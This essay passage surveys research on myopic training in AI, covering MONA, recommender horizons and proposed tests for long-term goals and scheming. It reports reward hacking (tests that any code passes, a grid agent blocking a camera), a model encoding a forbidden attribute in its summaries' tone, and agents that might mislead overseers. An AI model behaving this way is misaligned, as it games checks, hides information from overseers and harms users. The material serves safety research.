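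With a simple learning algorithm, the agents did not cooperate. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. An agent that cooperated by chance received the benefit in later rounds, scored well and was copied. Large populations often came to cooperate, even though each agent's own learning algorithm still took no account of the next round.

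Another standard algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes failed without any copying. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated in about 80% to 90% of rounds. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. Because this agent usually repeated its previous move, it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, and defected after defecting, which earned −0.5. Its estimate for cooperation was therefore about as high as its estimate for defection, although defecting always earned half a point more in the current round.

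These agents were tiny, and the experiment doesn't show how often anything similar happens when companies train language models. But it shows that neither the training code nor the behavior is enough on its own to reliably tell whether an agent is myopic. The discount factor in the code is zero, while a researcher who fitted a discounting model to the cooperating agents' choices would estimate it to be above 0.5.

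### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) builds a short horizon into training to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses early actions to set up later ones and earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits an action with the rewards that follow it.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each action is trained only on

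immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must give it without seeing what the action actually leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

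In a second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality in an application did not affect its performance.

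Both methods used the same rewards in these experiments, so the shorter horizon is the best explanation for the difference. But the evidence is narrow, because the language-model tasks had only two steps and the one longer task was a simple grid game. In that game, an agent with a longer optimization horizon learned to block a camera so that it could score twice.

A one-step horizon is not enough on its own. The researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with the outcome a fixed copy of the model reached when it completed the loan task from the agent's summary. The agent still optimized a single step, but it went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. The protection depends on both ignoring later rewards and keeping actual outcomes out of the approval.

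MONA also can't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as code that detects the expected tests and prints the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems, because it may reduce performance and developers can still catch most hacking in other ways. They intend it for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

### The case against myopic training

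One objection is that if the agent learns nothing from later outcomes, the overseer must predict them, and predicting a good result is much harder than recognizing one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably never have found that move, because no human overseer would have approved it.

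A more theoretical objection is that the same behavior can come from either kind of training. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s. An agent that maximizes approval one step at a time chooses the same actions as a far-sighted agent with discount factor γ and the reward

R = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions available there. Suppose an overseer gives 9 points for laying a foundation, because it makes possible a house worth 10 points in the next step. With a γ of 0.9, the equivalent reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for the foundation and 10 for the house. The far-sighted agent lays the foundation for the sake of the house, and the other agent lays it for the approval. This resembles the result by Magnac and Thesmar that observed choices can fit any discount factor if the current utilities are free to vary.

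The objection is right that a discount factor of zero does not by itself make an agent safe. But the equivalence holds only if the approval is already fixed and the agent cannot interfere with it. People make mistakes when they set rewards. A far-sighted agent will work to reach a situation where the reward is mistakenly high, whereas a one-step agent will act on a mistaken approval only when the approved action is already available. MONA's advantage comes from this difference and from the fact that the overseer does not know the outcome.

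Myopic training may also fail to produce a myopic model. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's argument that a model may learn to pursue goals of its own, whatever horizon was used in training. They agree that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacking but doesn't guarantee that the model won't do it. An agent trained on approval might also mislead its overseer, because it can gain by making an action look better than it is.

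### Systems that only look myopic

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how a one-step system can acquire a long horizon through the quantity it predicts. In 2016, YouTube chose each recommendation by its expected effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. Suppose one video holds a user for 10 minutes before they leave, and another holds them for 4 minutes but usually leads to 20 more minutes of other videos. A system that maximizes the viewing time of the next video picks the first, while one that maximizes session time picks the second, even though it also makes only one decision at a time.

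Retraining strengthens this effect. The rest of the session depends on what the system recommends next, so each round of new data includes the effects of its own improved choices. Carroll and colleagues prove that under idealized conditions, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as full reinforcement learning over the whole session. Real recommenders make noisy predictions and face changing audiences, so they may never reach that policy. Even so, the proof means that a developer can't show that a system is myopic by pointing out that it ranks one item at a time.

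A truly short horizon isn't always safer, either. In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. It loses 100 points on the first attempt because the user objects, then gains 100 on each later one because the user's views have changed. The system breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead after three, so it has no incentive to do this if its horizon is shorter than three steps. Clickbait, by contrast, earns more on the first click but loses the user's trust later, so only a short-sighted system chooses it. The paper notes that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon might also let a system discover how to make its users addicted.

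The same tension affects chatbots. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use "alignment myopia" for training that relies on what users prefer in the moment. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Their paper is a review and an argument, not an experiment, and they acknowledge that training methods are only one cause of such harms. They want developers to take long-term well-being into account, whereas Krueger and colleagues want to hide some long-term incentives from the learner. The two aims seem compatible under MONA, because an overseer could consider a user's long-term interests when approving a reply without training the model on what later happens to that user.

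We can't infer much about a model's discount rate from knowing that it was trained for immediate approval. A chatbot could advise every user to wait for the $110 and still flatter them, because both the advice and the flattery please people at the time.

### Testing language models directly

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic included two-option questions about "myopic reward" in a large collection of tests written with the help of language models. Like the questions in earlier sections, these offered a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. They measured myopia at most in the sense of steep discounting, and here too a model's answer may be a forecast, advice or part of a role. The models of that time were also much less capable than current ones.

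A test of steering comes closer to measuring foresight. Suppose a prompt tells a chatbot to pick at random between sentence A, an insult, and sentence B, a friendly greeting. The letters themselves are harmless, so a strong tendency to answer B might mean that the chatbot is avoiding the insult it would have to write next. But it might instead have learned to avoid any letter next to an insult, which takes no foresight. Researchers could compare a prompt that asks only for the letter with one that asks for the letter and then the sentence. If the chatbot avoided A more strongly when it also had to write the sentence, the upcoming text probably affected its choice.

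But accurate prediction could produce that result too. If the prompt describes an assistant that never says anything offensive, a good predictor will give A a low probability, because such an assistant would rarely begin an insult. Training on polite conversations could create the same expectation without the description. The model doesn't accept a worse prediction now for a better one later in either case. There is no such trade-off for a perfect predictor, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. A model that gets every next-word probability right therefore also gets the probability of the whole text right.

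A test of whether a model chooses tokens for their effect on later ones therefore needs a case where steering towards easily predicted text would distort the prediction. For example, a certain word in the training text might be followed by a strange symbol once in 10,000 times, and the symbol might always introduce a hundred repetitions of the letter "a". An accurate predictor should produce the symbol after that word about once in 10,000 times. A model that steered towards easy text would produce it more often. If developers have rewarded a model for whole replies, its training encourages it to choose early words for the sake of later ones. Finding such foresight would then not show whether the model gives any weight to what happens after the reply.

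For scheming, the most important question is whether a model's aims extend beyond the current episode. Joe Carlsmith argues in the report *Scheming AIs* that training models to pursue long-term goals makes such aims more likely, even if the training episodes are short. Testing for them requires at least two episodes. For example, an agent might have 100 steps for a programming task and be able to use ten of them to build a tool that would save 30 steps in a later, unrelated task. If its instructions and score cover only the first task, an agent with no aims beyond the episode should not build the tool.

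Building it could still be a habit, since good programmers often leave useful tools behind. A method from Krueger and colleagues could serve as a control. They rotated their agents through copies of the game, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever agent came next. This reduced cooperation to near the baseline in most versions of the game, but it did not work in their simulation of a news recommender. They rotated agents during training, but a researcher could make a similar change in a prompt. The table shows the behavior we would expect from different motives.

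| Who does the later task | Cares about its own later results | Wants to help whoever comes next | Builds tools out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | builds | builds | builds |
| Another company's model | does not build | builds | builds |
| Nobody | does not build | does not build | builds |

If the agent built the tool only when the same model would use it, that would be good evidence that the agent has a goal extending beyond the episode. The researcher would also need to vary how much the tool would later save, because a model might be imitating stories about AI systems that look after their successors.

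### What a discount rate cannot establish alone

A model's patience over money does not show that it has long-term goals, because the model may not value the later outcomes. If it places no value on an outcome, discounting makes no difference. GPT-4.1's low rate in *EconEvals*, for instance, may reflect financial knowledge rather than a goal. A model would show evidence of a goal if it repeatedly gave something up for the same later result, across different tasks, without being asked. The two-task experiment above tests for this.

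An impatient model is not necessarily safe, because harmful behaviour can bring immediate rewards, as with clickbait, flattery and code that hard-codes the test answers. Questionnaires also measure delays in weeks or months, whereas an agent can carry out a long plan in an hour. At an annual discount rate of 1,000%, an hour's delay reduces the value of a reward by only about 0.03%, so even extreme impatience over money would hardly discourage a harmful plan on that timescale. To support a claim of safety, researchers would need to show that the model turns down harmful gains that are available at once, and that it ignores later gains over the timescales on which it actually works.

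Inconsistent answers show that a particular question failed to reveal a stable time preference. They show that none exists only if the same question would have revealed one, which a planted discount factor can help to check. In the 30-model test, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly picked the second option when there was no deadline. That pattern doesn't show a lack of time preference, because someone with no time preference, linear utility and no other reason to want money early would always take the larger payment. If the task passes the planted-factor check, but the uninstructed model's choices follow no stable pattern on that task, in other formats or in its own actions, it is reasonable to say that the model has no stable preference about timing.

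Finally, a model that is patient in a questionnaire may not be patient as an agent. Its answers predict its actions only if the same disposition governs both. The games studied by Abels and colleagues give reason to doubt this, since the models played less generously than their answers to standard questions about generosity suggested. Even if the disposition is the same, a patient agent may not plan far enough ahead to see that waiting would be better, and its choices can then match those of an agent that discounts the future.

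A researcher could test for myopia with the prisoner's dilemma from Krueger and colleagues by fixing the loss from cooperating at half a point and varying b, the benefit in the next round. A language model that understands the game and plays to earn points should cooperate when δ × b is above 0.5, where δ is its discount factor per round. In a separate conversation, the researcher could ask the same model to choose between half a point now and b points in the next round. If δ is 0.83, the model should switch at a b of about 0.6 in both tasks. If it waits for 0.6 points in the questionnaire but starts to cooperate only when b reaches 2, its patient answers do not match how it plays. Adding the reward table to the prompt would then help to show whether shallow planning caused the mismatch.
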